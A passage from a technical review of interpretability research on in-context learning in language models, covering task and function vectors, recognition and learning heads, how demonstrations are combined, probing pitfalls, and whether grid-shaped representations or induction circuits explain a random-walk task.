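Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, used a related measure, mainly on DeepSeek-Coder 7B. For each pair of tasks, they divided the average variance within the tasks by the squared distance between the tasks' average activations. Suppose the activations are single numbers, 1 and 3 for one task and 7 and 9 for another. Both variances are 1 and the averages are 6 apart, so the ratio is 1/36. A low ratio means prompts for the same task have much more similar activations than prompts for different tasks.

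On simple tasks with letters and lists, the ratio fell through the early layers and rose again through the later ones. The researchers call these two stages compression and expansion. The ratio was lowest at the layer where inserting a task vector worked best. Around that layer, the model's output stage also began to produce the right answer when the researchers applied it directly to the intermediate activation. The same pattern appeared in several other models, including Mamba, which doesn't use attention, but not in a model with random weights.

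The term "expansion" suggests that the later layers bring in the query. The rising ratio doesn't show this, because the query stayed fixed in the letter tasks while the demonstrations varied. Answers read from intermediate layers are better evidence, because they show directly when the result becomes available.

The ratio also helps explain why some wrong demonstrations do little harm. With up to 40% of the labels wrong, the lowest ratio stayed below 1 and accuracy hardly changed. Jiang and colleagues found that with more errors the tasks became hard to distinguish and accuracy fell quickly.

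### Recognising a task and learning its labels

So far, "recognising the task" has meant identifying something the model can already do. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated this ability from learning a new rule. They call the first task recognition and the second task learning, and they varied the labels to measure each:

- With random labels, a film review might be marked "positive" or "negative" regardless of its content. The demonstrations still show that the task is about sentiment, so a model can do well by recognising it.
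- With abstract labels, "positive" and "negative" become symbols such as 0 and 1, assigned at random in each prompt. The model then has to learn from the demonstrations which symbol means what.

The experiments covered GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets. With random labels, even the smallest models scored above chance. A GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat chance by about 10 points when given eight demonstrations. Accuracy hardly improved with larger models or more demonstrations. With abstract labels, small models did poorly, but accuracy rose steeply with model size and the number of demonstrations. Given 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the correct natural ones.

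Pan and colleagues add that task learning might itself work by mapping the new labels onto concepts the model already knows. The lookup that Gao and Gao found fits this suggestion, because it failed for classes the models did not represent.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads that recognise the task and those that learn it. A model's output stage scores each word using a vector for that word. Their recognition score measures how much of a head's output lies in the space spanned by the labels' vectors. Their learning score measures how strongly that part of the output favours the right label over the wrong ones.

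For example, let the output vectors be (1, 0, 0) for the right label and (0, 1, 0) for the wrong one. A head that adds (3, 3, 1) raises both labels equally. Its recognition score is √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 and its learning score is zero. A head that adds (1, −1, 2) has a recognition score of only 1.4 but the highest possible learning score, because it raises the right label and lowers the wrong one.

In Llama 3 8B, researchers removed the top 3% of heads of each kind, recognition and learning, and averaged the results over seven datasets. Without the recognition heads, the share of answers that were one of the labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Without the learning heads, that share fell by only about 10%, but accuracy fell by about 30%. The model still usually answered with a label, but it chose the wrong one more often.

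Yang and colleagues got consistent results when they changed the prompt. When they scrambled the letters of the demonstrations, leaving no rule to learn, removing the learning heads made little difference. When they swapped the labels in the demonstrations, removing these heads even raised accuracy, because the model then followed the misleading rule less closely.

The recognition heads come later than the learning heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 3% of recognition heads are at layer 26 of 32 on average, and the learning heads at layer 17. The order was the same in all six models studied. Recognition here means making the labels more likely than all other words, which explains why it can come after learning the rule. In layer-by-layer measurements, the right label overtakes the wrong one after a few layers, while the labels overtake unrelated words much later.

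These heads therefore seem to prepare the model to answer with one of the labels, and the model may have identified the task earlier. The measure also favours late layers, because it compares a head's output with the vectors of the output stage. An earlier head could represent "this is about sentiment" in a different form and score low.

It is also not entirely clear how recognition heads relate to induction heads. Yang and colleagues report a large overlap between the two, but they define an induction head by its attention to the labels in the demonstrations, whereas Olsson and colleagues use a copying test.

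### Comparing the depths

The results are easier to compare as fractions of the network's depth:

| What the experiment locates | Model | Layer | Fraction of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer chosen for adding function vectors | GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama 2 70B | 9 of 28, 15 of 44, 26 of 80 | 0.32–0.34 |
| Task most decodable | Llama 3.1 8B | 13–15 of 32 | 0.41–0.47 |
| Examples no longer needed, French to English | LLaMA 7B | 14 of 32 | 0.44 |
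| Examples no longer needed, English to French | LLaMA 7B | 18 of 32 | 0.56 |
| Examples no longer needed, both directions | BLOOM 3B | 15–20 of 30 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Examples no longer needed, both directions | GPT-Neo 2.7B | 25 of 32 | 0.78 |
| Average position of learning heads | Llama 3.1 8B | 17 of 32 | 0.53 |
| Average position of recognition heads | Llama 3.1 8B | 26 of 32 | 0.81 |

These layer numbers can differ even for the same model and task. A vector has to be inserted before the layers that use it, so it can work below the layer where the model normally completes its own version. Hiding the demonstrations stops having an effect only once the model has finished extracting information from them, so that test tends to give a later layer. Tasks may be easiest to decode somewhere between those two layers. The recognition heads act at a different step, the choice of words for the answer.

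The layer where a vector works when inserted may not be the layer where the model produces it. In one experiment, Yang and colleagues summed the outputs of the recognition heads, most of which are in the upper layers, and added the result at layer 16 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. This restored most of the accuracy that the model normally gets from demonstrations.

The layer at which a model stops needing the examples also varies between models. GPT-Neo and BLOOM are about the same size and did the same translation task, but GPT-Neo needed the examples until a much later layer. Sia and colleagues suspect that training data may explain some of the differences between models. Giving the layer as a fraction of the model's depth can mislead even within one model family. Hendel and colleagues found that task vectors worked best at a similar layer number in LLaMA models of different depths, so the fraction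 must be smaller in the deeper models.

For tasks a model already knows, the first three methods give broadly consistent evidence that the middle of the network matters, but they do not show that every model recognises every task at the same layer.

### How reliable the inserted vectors are

Most of the successful insertions come from a few models and simple tasks with short answers. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested task vectors and function vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families. The results varied greatly. The vectors did not improve performance in many models and made it worse in some. A task vector that works in one model is therefore weak evidence about language models in general, even though it is good evidence about that model.

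The original studies already contained signs of this. Todd and colleagues tried their function vectors with 20 other prompt templates in GPT-J. Without demonstrations, accuracy averaged 40.0%, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. The best source of a vector also depends on the task. Yang and colleagues got the best classification results with vectors from recognition heads in most models, but vectors from learning heads usually worked better for writing film reviews with a given sentiment. In Yi-34B, inserting vectors made the reviews worse.

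An insertion can fail even if the model has a representation of the task. The representation may be spread over several positions or layers, or the vector may have been inserted in the wrong place. The vector may also contain information besides the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) found this in two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen 2.5 models.

They presented seven relations, such as antonyms and cause and effect, in three formats: word pairs in English, word pairs in another language, and multiple-choice questions. For the same relation, function vectors from word pairs were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the vectors don't represent only the relation. The 20 templates in the earlier study differed only in the wording and punctuation around the pairs, which may explain why the vectors had seemed so robust.

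The consequences are visible in the answers. In one test, the prompt mixed antonyms with French translations and ended with the query "salty". Llama 3.1 70B favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. Opiełka and colleagues then added antonym vectors from each format:

| Format that the vector came from | Largest change with the function vector | Change for "sweet" with the concept vector |
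|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 points | +49 points |
| French word pairs | The beginning of a French word, +31 points | +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions mainly made the model start its answer with a bracket, as the answers in those questions did. The concept vectors in the last column come from different heads. The researchers chose these heads because their outputs were similar for the same relation in any format, without testing whether they affected the answer. The top five heads of each kind did not overlap in any of the four models, although both kinds were in similar layers.

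Concept vectors were more consistent across formats than function vectors, but they had almost no effect when the prompt contained only the query. They could strengthen a relation that the demonstrations had already introduced, whereas function vectors could also introduce one.

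## How information from several demonstrations is combined

A function vector acts at a single position, the last token of the prompt, but its information comes from several demonstrations. In the simplest scheme, each label token would summarise its own demonstration, and the last token would pool these summaries. In "France → Paris, Georgia → Tbilisi, Peru →", the model would then process the second pair as if the first were absent. Attention also allows the second pair to draw on the first, which could, for example, help the model identify "Georgia" as the country rather than the American state.

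### Cutting the links between demonstrations

*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* compares these possibilities in Gemma-2 2B on five tasks that the model does well: copying a word, capitalising it, putting a verb into the past tense, naming an athlete's sport and naming a country's capital. To cut the attention link from position A to position B, the researchers ran a second prompt with random words in place of all inputs and labels, then gave B the keys and values of A from that run in every layer and head. Other positions still received A's original keys and values. The second prompt kept the tabs and line breaks, so B lost the content of the demonstrations but still received information about their format. The ablations by Cho and colleagues removed connections entirely, so they could not separate the effect of losing the content from that of losing the format.

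The researchers first kept only the links that independent summaries need: from each input to its own label, from the labels to the last token, and from the query to the last token. They then added links between demonstrations, choosing the simplest set that worked well for each task in the 2B model. The table shows the accuracy with ten demonstrations in that model and in the 27B version:

| Task | 2B, all links | 2B, independent summaries | 2B, selected links added | 27B, all links | 27B, independent summaries | 27B, selected links added |
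|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | None needed | 100% | 99% | None needed |
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% | 100% | 88% | 98% |
| Athlete's sport | 91% | 80% | 87% | 97% | 86% | 94% |
| Capital | 88% | 41% | 80% | 89% | 80% | 89% |
| Capitalisation | 99% | 55% | 97% | 100% | 34% | 90% |

With independent summaries, the 2B model keeps at least 85% of its normal accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on capitals and capitalisation. With the selected links, it keeps at least 90% on every task. So do the 9B and 27B models, even though the researchers chose the links using only the 2B model. But with five demonstrations, the 2B model keeps only 78% of its normal accuracy on capitals and 81% on the past tense, so the selected links leave out something that affects accuracy at some prompt lengths.

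Larger models don't consistently depend more or less on links between demonstrations. Independent summaries of the demonstrations are nearly enough for the capitals task at 27B, but on the capitalisation task they work even less well at 27B than at 2B. The capitalisation task needs links from each label to all later labels. On the capitals task, links between the inputs raise the 2B model's accuracy from 41% to 81%, while links between the labels raise it to 61%.

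The researchers used gradients to estimate the importance of individual heads and links. They found that information moves between demonstrations mostly in the lower half of the layers, and that the last token pools it in the middle and upper layers. Most of the function vector heads help with this pooling. The two steps overlap somewhat, since one of these heads, in layer 12 of 26, also passes information from one label to the next in the capitals task.

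Small regression models also benefit from such links. The same researchers trained transformers with 4 to 12 layers on linear regression and blocked selected links throughout training. When the models could only summarize each example independently, the shallow ones did much worse than ordinary transformers of the same depth. Allowing each label to read earlier labels closed most or all of the gap. The researchers had expected shallow models to need these links more, because deep models have more layers for further computation at the query.

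### What passes between demonstrations

To find out what each link carries, the researchers replaced its content with activations from prompts that differed in a specific way. They tested the links from the labels to the last token with three kinds of prompt:

- With correct pairs for other countries, accuracy did not suffer. These links therefore don't need to carry the particular words.
- With wrong pairs of the right kind, such as France with London, the model failed on four of the five tasks. It needs to know how the label relates to the input. On athletes and sports, however, it kept more than 90% of its accuracy, presumably because knowing that the answer is a sport is enough to retrieve the right one.
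- With random words, it failed on those four tasks and also did badly on sports.

The links between demonstrations carry less specific information. In the task of naming a country's capital, the links between inputs mattered only because they conveyed that the inputs are countries, and the links between labels only because they conveyed that the labels are capitals. Without this information, the model often repeated the query. In the capitalisation task with three demonstrations, the links between labels carried more than the kind of word. Accuracy was 89% with the links intact, 81% when they carried unrelated capitalised words, and 56% when they carried random words.

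The pooling did not depend on which demonstrations resembled the query. When the researchers took the attention queries or keys for this step from another valid prompt, accuracy changed by at most four percentage points. By contrast, the heads that Gao and Gao call readers attend to labels whose class matches the query. The difference arises because any country paired with its capital shows what the task is, but when the labels are arbitrary, only some demonstrations contain the right answer.

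### Demonstrations that fit two tasks

Some English verbs, such as "put", don't change in the past tense, so the pair "put → put" fits both the past-tense task and simple copying. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* reports a test where seven of ten demonstrations are ambiguous in this way. The intact 2B model was right 95% of the time. With independent summaries, its accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 93% when no demonstration was ambiguous. Adding links between neighbouring inputs and between neighbouring labels raised it only to 68%, while a larger set of links, including some through the tabs, raised it to 90%.

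The ambiguous pairs might learn from the clear ones that the task is the past tense. Or the clear pairs might change in response to the ambiguous ones, so that they count for more. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers replaced what the last token reads from one group with activations from prompts that contained only ambiguous or only clear pairs:

| Labels whose information is replaced | Replacement from all-ambiguous prompts | Replacement from all-clear prompts |
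|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous demonstrations | 90% | 94% |
| Clear demonstrations | 2% | 46% |

Accuracy without any replacement was 90%, so any information the ambiguous pairs receive from the clear ones is unnecessary. The 46% is more surprising, because the replacement came from valid past-tense demonstrations that lacked only the influence of ambiguous pairs earlier in the prompt.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely explanation. The earlier patches replaced keys and values together, so they could not distinguish a change in what a clear pair contributes from a change in how much attention it receives. Wang and colleagues separated the two. When they cut the links between demonstrations, three clear pairs among ten received 32% of the attention that function vector heads gave to the demonstrations, about an even share. With the links intact, the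 three pairs received 61%.

To compare the effects of attention and content, the researchers built function vectors with queries and keys from either the intact or the cut model, and values from either one. They measured how well each vector restored the task in a prompt without demonstrations. Suppose accuracy is 40% with everything from the cut model, 60% with only the queries and keys from the intact model, 45% with only the values from the intact model, and 70% with both. The intact model's queries and keys add 20 points when combined with the cut model's values and 25 when combined with the intact model's values, an average of 22.5. The intact model's values add 5 or 10 points, an average of 7.5. In the actual experiments on Gemma-2 and Llama 3 models, queries and keys also usually contributed more, while the effect of the values varied and was sometimes harmful.

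### A weighted sum of demonstrations

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the pooling is additive. They let the last token read only demonstration i and the query, which gave a vector vᵢ for that demonstration. They then approximated the function vector for the full prompt as

v ≈ Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ,

with one weight for each place in the prompt, shared by all prompts in a batch. The approximation was close, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 to the actual vector (1 means the same direction). When inserted into prompts without demonstrations, the reconstructed vectors also had most of the original effect.

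Part of this follows from the architecture, since an attention head always outputs a weighted sum over positions. It is less obvious that the same weights should work for many different prompts. Demonstrations can also affect one another even when their contributions are added. In the intact model, each vᵢ can already contain information from earlier demonstrations, and changes in attention alter its weight in the sum.

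Further demonstrations may mainly strengthen a mechanism that is already active after the first. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) examines Gemma-2 2B on patterns of arbitrary tokens such as A B A, where the model must supply the last token. With one demonstration, the model was right only 17% of the time, but the heads involved could already be detected through interventions. By ten demonstrations, the contribution of individual heads had grown up to eightfold.

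### Why changing one position can fail

In *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the work on task vectors. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five demonstrations of one task, such as repeating a word, and replaced activations with averages from ten prompts for a different task, such as capitalising a word. They counted a transfer when the model's answer was correct for the second task.

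A probe could identify the task perfectly at the last token of the final demonstration from layer 4 upwards, but replacing the activation there did not transfer the task in any of the 28 layers. Replacing the activation at the first token of the query did not transfer it either. When Cheng and Zhang replaced the activations at all the label tokens at layer 8, capitalisation transferred into the word-repeating prompts 94% of the time. Replacing those at all the demonstration tokens raised this to 96%, while replacing only those at the inputs had no effect.

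The most important difference from the task-vector experiments is the position of the patched activation. Hendel and colleagues replaced the activation at the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, and the model usually performed the inserted task even when the demonstrations conflicted with it. Cheng and Zhang ended their prompts with the query followed by "Out:" and seem never to have patched that final token. They changed one earlier token, so the final token could still receive information from all the other demonstrations.

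The two results are therefore compatible. The demonstrations hold the information separately at first, and the last token collects it later. Cheng and Zhang's results by layer fit this sequence. Replacing the demonstrations transferred the task 96% of the time at layer 8, but only 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16, by which point the last token had probably collected most of the information needed for the task.

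Cheng and Zhang suggest that function vectors succeed because averaging over prompts captures the distributed information. This can't be the whole explanation, because their own single-position replacements were also averages, and Hendel and colleagues extracted a working vector from a single set of demonstrations.

The 96% also describes one favourable pair of tasks. Cheng and Zhang give an average of 16.7% over all 56 ordered pairs, and the individual results they list average only 12.3%. Some of the apparent successes are hard to interpret:

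- Capitalisation "transferred" into a task of doubling numbers 100% of the time. But a number has no capital form, so a model that merely copied the query would get full marks. Copying the query is also a common error when a model loses information about the task.
- Repeating a word "transferred" perfectly into a task of repeating it N times when N was 2, and not at all when N was 3 or 4. With N = 2, both tasks have the same answer, so the model would have scored 100% even if the intervention had done nothing.

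Cheng and Zhang use the second result as evidence that models store a template for the output, including its length, rather than the abstract task. Their evidence for sensitivity to format is better, since ordinary capitalisation did not transfer to a task that also adds a full stop after the capitalised word. But sentiment classification transferred 95–100% of the time between the labels "positive"/"negative" and "good"/"bad", so the stored information isn't tied to particular label words.

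When Cheng and Zhang replaced ten of the roughly 19 label tokens, the transfer rate was only 10%, compared with 90% when they replaced all of them. They conclude that there is little redundancy and that each position contributes necessary information. But the remaining tokens still represented the original task, so the model had conflicting information about which task to perform. When they added noise to the last token of the final demonstration, accuracy did not fall, which suggests that the other tokens held enough information to make up for the loss.

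### Demonstrations that contradict each other

Unlike an ambiguous demonstration, a wrong one is incompatible with the right task, and a model that combines the evidence sensibly should follow the majority. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found that four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models often fail to do this. The models had to infer an unknown arithmetic operation from examples such as "3 ? 4 = 7" in one task, and learn the meanings of invented words in the other. The researchers changed one demonstration to follow a different rule.

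This change lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58 points in the arithmetic task. Accuracy still fell when the prompt contained eight demonstrations and seven of them were correct. When the change turned a right answer into a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule in 81% of cases for Qwen3-4B and 71% for Llama-3.2-3B.

Giving more attention to informative demonstrations may not help a model reject corrupted ones. A model can discount "2 ? 2 = 4" because it fits both addition and multiplication. But if the task is addition, a corrupted "3 ? 4 = 12" indicates multiplication as clearly as "3 ? 4 = 7" indicates addition. To reject the corrupted demonstration, the model would have to compare it with the majority.

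Jiao and colleagues found that probes could detect both rules in the early and middle layers. To see when the model settles on one, they changed the prompt to ask for the rule and read predictions directly from each layer. The predictions became confident only near the last layer. One corrupted demonstration lowered the final probability of the right rule from 0.53 to 0.39 and raised the probability of the wrong rule from zero to 0.22. Information from the wrong demonstration therefore seems to remain after pooling and to counteract the other demonstrations until late in the network.

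The researchers also looked for the attention heads responsible. Some heads in the early and middle layers attend strongly to particular demonstrations and react strongly when these change. Other heads in the late layers reduce their support for the right answer. Removing eight heads of the first kind improved the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B on corrupted prompts by a relative 11%, but removing five made no difference. No removal improved Qwen3-4B by more than 2%. Removing random heads slightly lowered accuracy in every model. The selected heads contribute to the problem, but in some models they evidently account for only a small part of it.

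A transformer can learn to be more robust to wrong labels in its demonstrations. In *Learning to grok* (2024), a small four-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic largely withstood wrong labels in about 40% of its demonstrations if the sequence was long, but a two-layer version did not.

### The type of task and the individual pairs

In the experiments on capitals, the last token needed the relationship between countries and capitals, not the individual pairs. Other prompts require both. If a demonstration gives "Tim → tennis" and the query is "Tim", the model has to recognise that the answer is a sport and retrieve the right one. Kim (2025) argues in *Task Schema and Binding* that separate mechanisms handle these two steps.

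Kim patched the output of MLPs at the last token, at about 75–92% of the network's depth. When the patched-in output came from a prompt that paired names with foods, the total probability of food words rose in every trial. Averaged over eight transformers, patching from another prompt of the same type preserved 114% of the demonstrations' effect, while patching from a different type preserved only 1%. So the output of these MLPs depends strongly on the type of task. At this depth, though, it may already be promoting words for the answer, as Yang and colleagues' late recognition heads do, instead of representing the task more abstractly.

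To transfer an individual pair, Kim replaced the whole residual stream at layer 22 of 24 in OPT-1.3B with the one from a prompt where Tim plays basketball. The model then answered "basketball" instead of "tennis" 62% of the time.

The 100% and 62% figures measure different things, so the contrast between them doesn't establish the double dissociation that Kim claims, in which each step can change without the other. Any rise in the probability of food words counted as success in the first test, whereas the second required one particular word to become the model's top answer. The second intervention also replaced everything in the residual stream, including what earlier MLPs had added about the type of task. A stronger test would apply both interventions to the same prompts and measure both outcomes for each.

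The model failed to produce the right pairing in 11 of 24 test cases. In eight of these it gave a label from another demonstration, and in none did it give the answer it preferred without demonstrations. Kim attributes the eight errors to a bias towards recent demonstrations, but the category includes labels from any other demonstration, recent or not. These few errors suggest that the model sometimes retrieves the wrong pair even when it gives the right kind of answer.

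## When information found by a probe is not used

A probe can identify a task from an activation even when patching that activation fails to transfer the task, as in the experiments by Cheng and Zhang. Probing only requires the information to be present, whereas patching works only if later layers depend on it.

Activations can contain information that later layers don't use. Suppose each input has two entries and the label depends only on the first, but the activations at the input token encode both at every layer. A probe for the second entry will succeed at every layer, even though changing that entry doesn't change the network's answer.

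### Control tasks

A probe is a trained model, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the activations represent. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model that isn't a transformer. For comparison, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. ELMo can't represent these invented categories, so a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's label.

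Hewitt and Liang call this a control task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Probe and activations | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
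| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained layers above ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large MLP probe was hardly more accurate than the linear one but could memorise almost the whole control task, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. The layer with the best probe score is also not necessarily where a property is located. Layer 1 scored slightly higher than layer 2, but its control score was higher too, so its advantage may only mean that the identity of the word is easier to read there.

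*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. Its example is the word "love", which can be a noun or a verb but gets the same label every time in a control task. The best way to solve such a task is therefore to memorise each word's label.

Researchers can also design a control to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.26 to 0.28 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

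Memorisation is not much of a concern in the regression experiments, because every input is a new random vector and Guo and colleagues measured probe errors on held-out sequences. But even a highly selective probe may have found information the model doesn't use, and control tasks can't detect that.

### Probes that point in the wrong direction

A linear probe for a single number has one weight vector, which defines a direction in activation space. If the model uses the number in the form the probe found, moving the activation along this direction should change the output accordingly. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* that ordinary least squares, the usual way of fitting probes, can produce directions that fail this test.

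Their explanation starts by describing the activations with uncorrelated coordinates, known as principal components. The weight that the probe gives to each component is then

w = c / (v + λ/n),

where c is the component's covariance with the target, v is its variance, n is the number of activations and λ is the ridge penalty. In ordinary least squares λ is zero, so a component that barely varies can get a very large weight.

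For example, suppose the target has a variance of 4. Component A has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with the target, so it explains 25% of the target's variance. Component B has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 with the target, so it explains only 0.25%. Least squares gives A a weight of 0.5 and B a weight of 10, so the probe points almost entirely along B. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.49 and 0.01, so the probe points almost entirely along A.

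In a finite sample, even a component unrelated to the target has some covariance with it by chance. If the component's variance is tiny, dividing the covariance by it gives a large weight. Moving the activation along B far enough to change the probe's prediction by 1 would probably have no effect on the model, because it takes a shift of only 0.1.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two models. The first was a four-layer transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol well, the model has to track the probability of each state, which the researchers could calculate exactly. They fitted the probes on all possible sequences of up to eight symbols, which eliminates chance covariance.

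The second model was Llama-2-7B, with 8,000 prompts about people born in the 20th century. Each probe predicted the year of birth from the layer 8 activation at the end of the name. To test a direction, the researchers took the activation for one person and replaced its component along that direction with the component for another person. They then checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to the second person's.

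For reference, they also used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which trains a direction on the results of such interventions instead of on prediction. The table gives mean squared errors:

| Model | Method | Prediction error | Intervention error | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
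| Toy | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | – |

In both models, the least-squares probe predicted best, but intervening along its direction had almost no effect on the output. Its intervention error in Llama was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe predicted less well, but its direction worked nearly as well as the one trained on interventions.

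Testing a probe on held-out data doesn't always reveal that the model doesn't use the direction the probe found. In Llama, the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on new prompts, while the ridge probe's stayed at about 0.28. In the toy model, however, the least-squares probe predicted held-out sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, even though the least-squares direction had no effect on the model's output.

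The strength of the regularisation also matters. Prediction error rose steadily with λ, while intervention error fell and then rose, so Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by intervention. They chose it with the same kind of test that they used to report success, which favours ridge, but only a little because they had about a dozen values to choose from. The theory explains why least squares can fail but doesn't guarantee that ridge will succeed. In Llama, even the best direction left almost half of the original error.

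Guo and colleagues also fitted their probes by linear regression, so unless they added a suitable penalty, the probes' directions may not be the ones the model uses. They had over 90,000 activations with 256 entries each, which makes chance covariance a smaller problem than in Llama, where there were only about two prompts per entry. But a large sample may not be enough, because least squares also failed in the toy model, which had no chance covariance at all.

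The finding that a linear formula can recover Φ(x), and does so best in the lower layers, still stands because it depends on the size of the probe's error, not on the probe's direction. It doesn't show whether the upper layers read Φ(x) from the same part of the activation as the probe, and Emneby and colleagues did not retest the regression model. The result of the pasting experiment also stands, since it doesn't depend on probe directions.

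### Words arranged on a hidden graph

Information can also be easy to see in a model's activations even when it is unclear whether the model uses it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a 4 × 4 grid. They took a random walk on the grid, moving to a neighbouring word at each step, and gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of words visited. They scored the model by the total probability it gave to the neighbours of the current word.

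The researchers then averaged the recent activations for each word and plotted these averages along the two directions in which they varied most. After enough steps, the plot looked like the grid, with neighbouring words close together. The shape formed shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the graph and that this lets it predict the next word.

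To check whether copying could explain the result instead, they calculated how the chance that a word has already appeared in the prompt grows with the prompt's length. On a ring of 50 words, the chance that a given word has appeared after 50 random draws is 1 − (49/50)⁵⁰ ≈ 64%, and the chance that it has appeared at least twice is 26%. The model's accuracy followed neither curve, rising slowly at first and then faster. But these curves describe copying that works perfectly as soon as a word has appeared once or twice, and an induction head may need more repetitions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reuses the task with similar reference lines, but only to mark when copying becomes possible.

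In a preliminary intervention, Park and colleagues also moved the activation of the current word to another word's place in the plot and checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word. On the grid, this happened 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the intervention. Adjusting a third direction as well raised the rate to 68%. But these directions also distinguish the words from each other, so the intervention may have made the current word look like the other one. An induction head would then copy the other word's neighbours without using the grid.

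#### The case for copying

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the shape is a by-product. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so an induction head that repeats the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word will always give a valid answer.

The shape could come from the previous-token heads that induction heads rely on. These heads add information about the preceding word, which is always a neighbour, to the current one. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's activation then contains a mixture of its neighbours. For example, suppose four words in a row, A, B, C and D, are represented by perpendicular vectors of length one. Adding the average of its neighbours to each vector turns A into A + B, B into B + (A + C)/2, and so on. The dot products of A's new vector with the new vectors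 for B, C and D are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, so similarity now falls with distance. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors, and a single round of mixing produced a clear grid.

To test the explanation in Llama-3.1-8B, Arditi set the outputs of selected attention heads to zero. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, instead removed the part of the activation that contains the shape, a subspace with three dimensions. The combined results are:

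| Study | What the researcher removed | Accuracy | Grid shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi | Nothing | About 0.90 | Present |
| Arditi | 32 random heads | About 0.85 | Not reported |
| Arditi | 4 induction heads | About 0.60 | Not reported |
| Arditi | 32 induction heads | About 0.40 | Present |
| Arditi | 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 | Lost |
| Ransome | Nothing | 0.894 | Present |
| Ransome | Random three-dimensional subspace | 0.897 | Not reported |
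| Ransome | Subspace containing the shape | 0.695 | Removed |
| Ransome | 32 previous-token heads | 0.28 | Not reported |
| Ransome | The same heads and the subspace | 0.20 | Removed |

Guessing at random among the words would give an accuracy of 0.188. The most informative result is that ablating the top 32 induction heads cut accuracy by more than half while the grid remained visible, so the grid alone is not enough for the model to do the task well. Accuracy without those heads still stayed well above chance and continued to rise with more context, so the ablations don't establish the conference abstract's stronger claim that performance is "fully explained" by induction circuits.

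Arditi also points out that the account of the shape does not explain why the grid appears only after many words, when previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) may help explain the delay. It describes representations that converge both over the context and across layers, and proves that this process favours smooth arrangements, in which neighbours have similar representations.

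Ransome concludes that the shape contributes significantly to how the copying heads improve performance, because removing the subspace lowered accuracy by 20 points. The drop shows that the model uses something in that subspace, but it may not be the arrangement of the words. Removing the subspace also removes some of the information that distinguishes words, which induction heads need to find earlier occurrences of a word. The random subspace is a weak control because three random dimensions out of 4,096 contain almost none of the variation between words. A better control would remove the same amount of variation as the original subspace contains.

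#### The case for two processes

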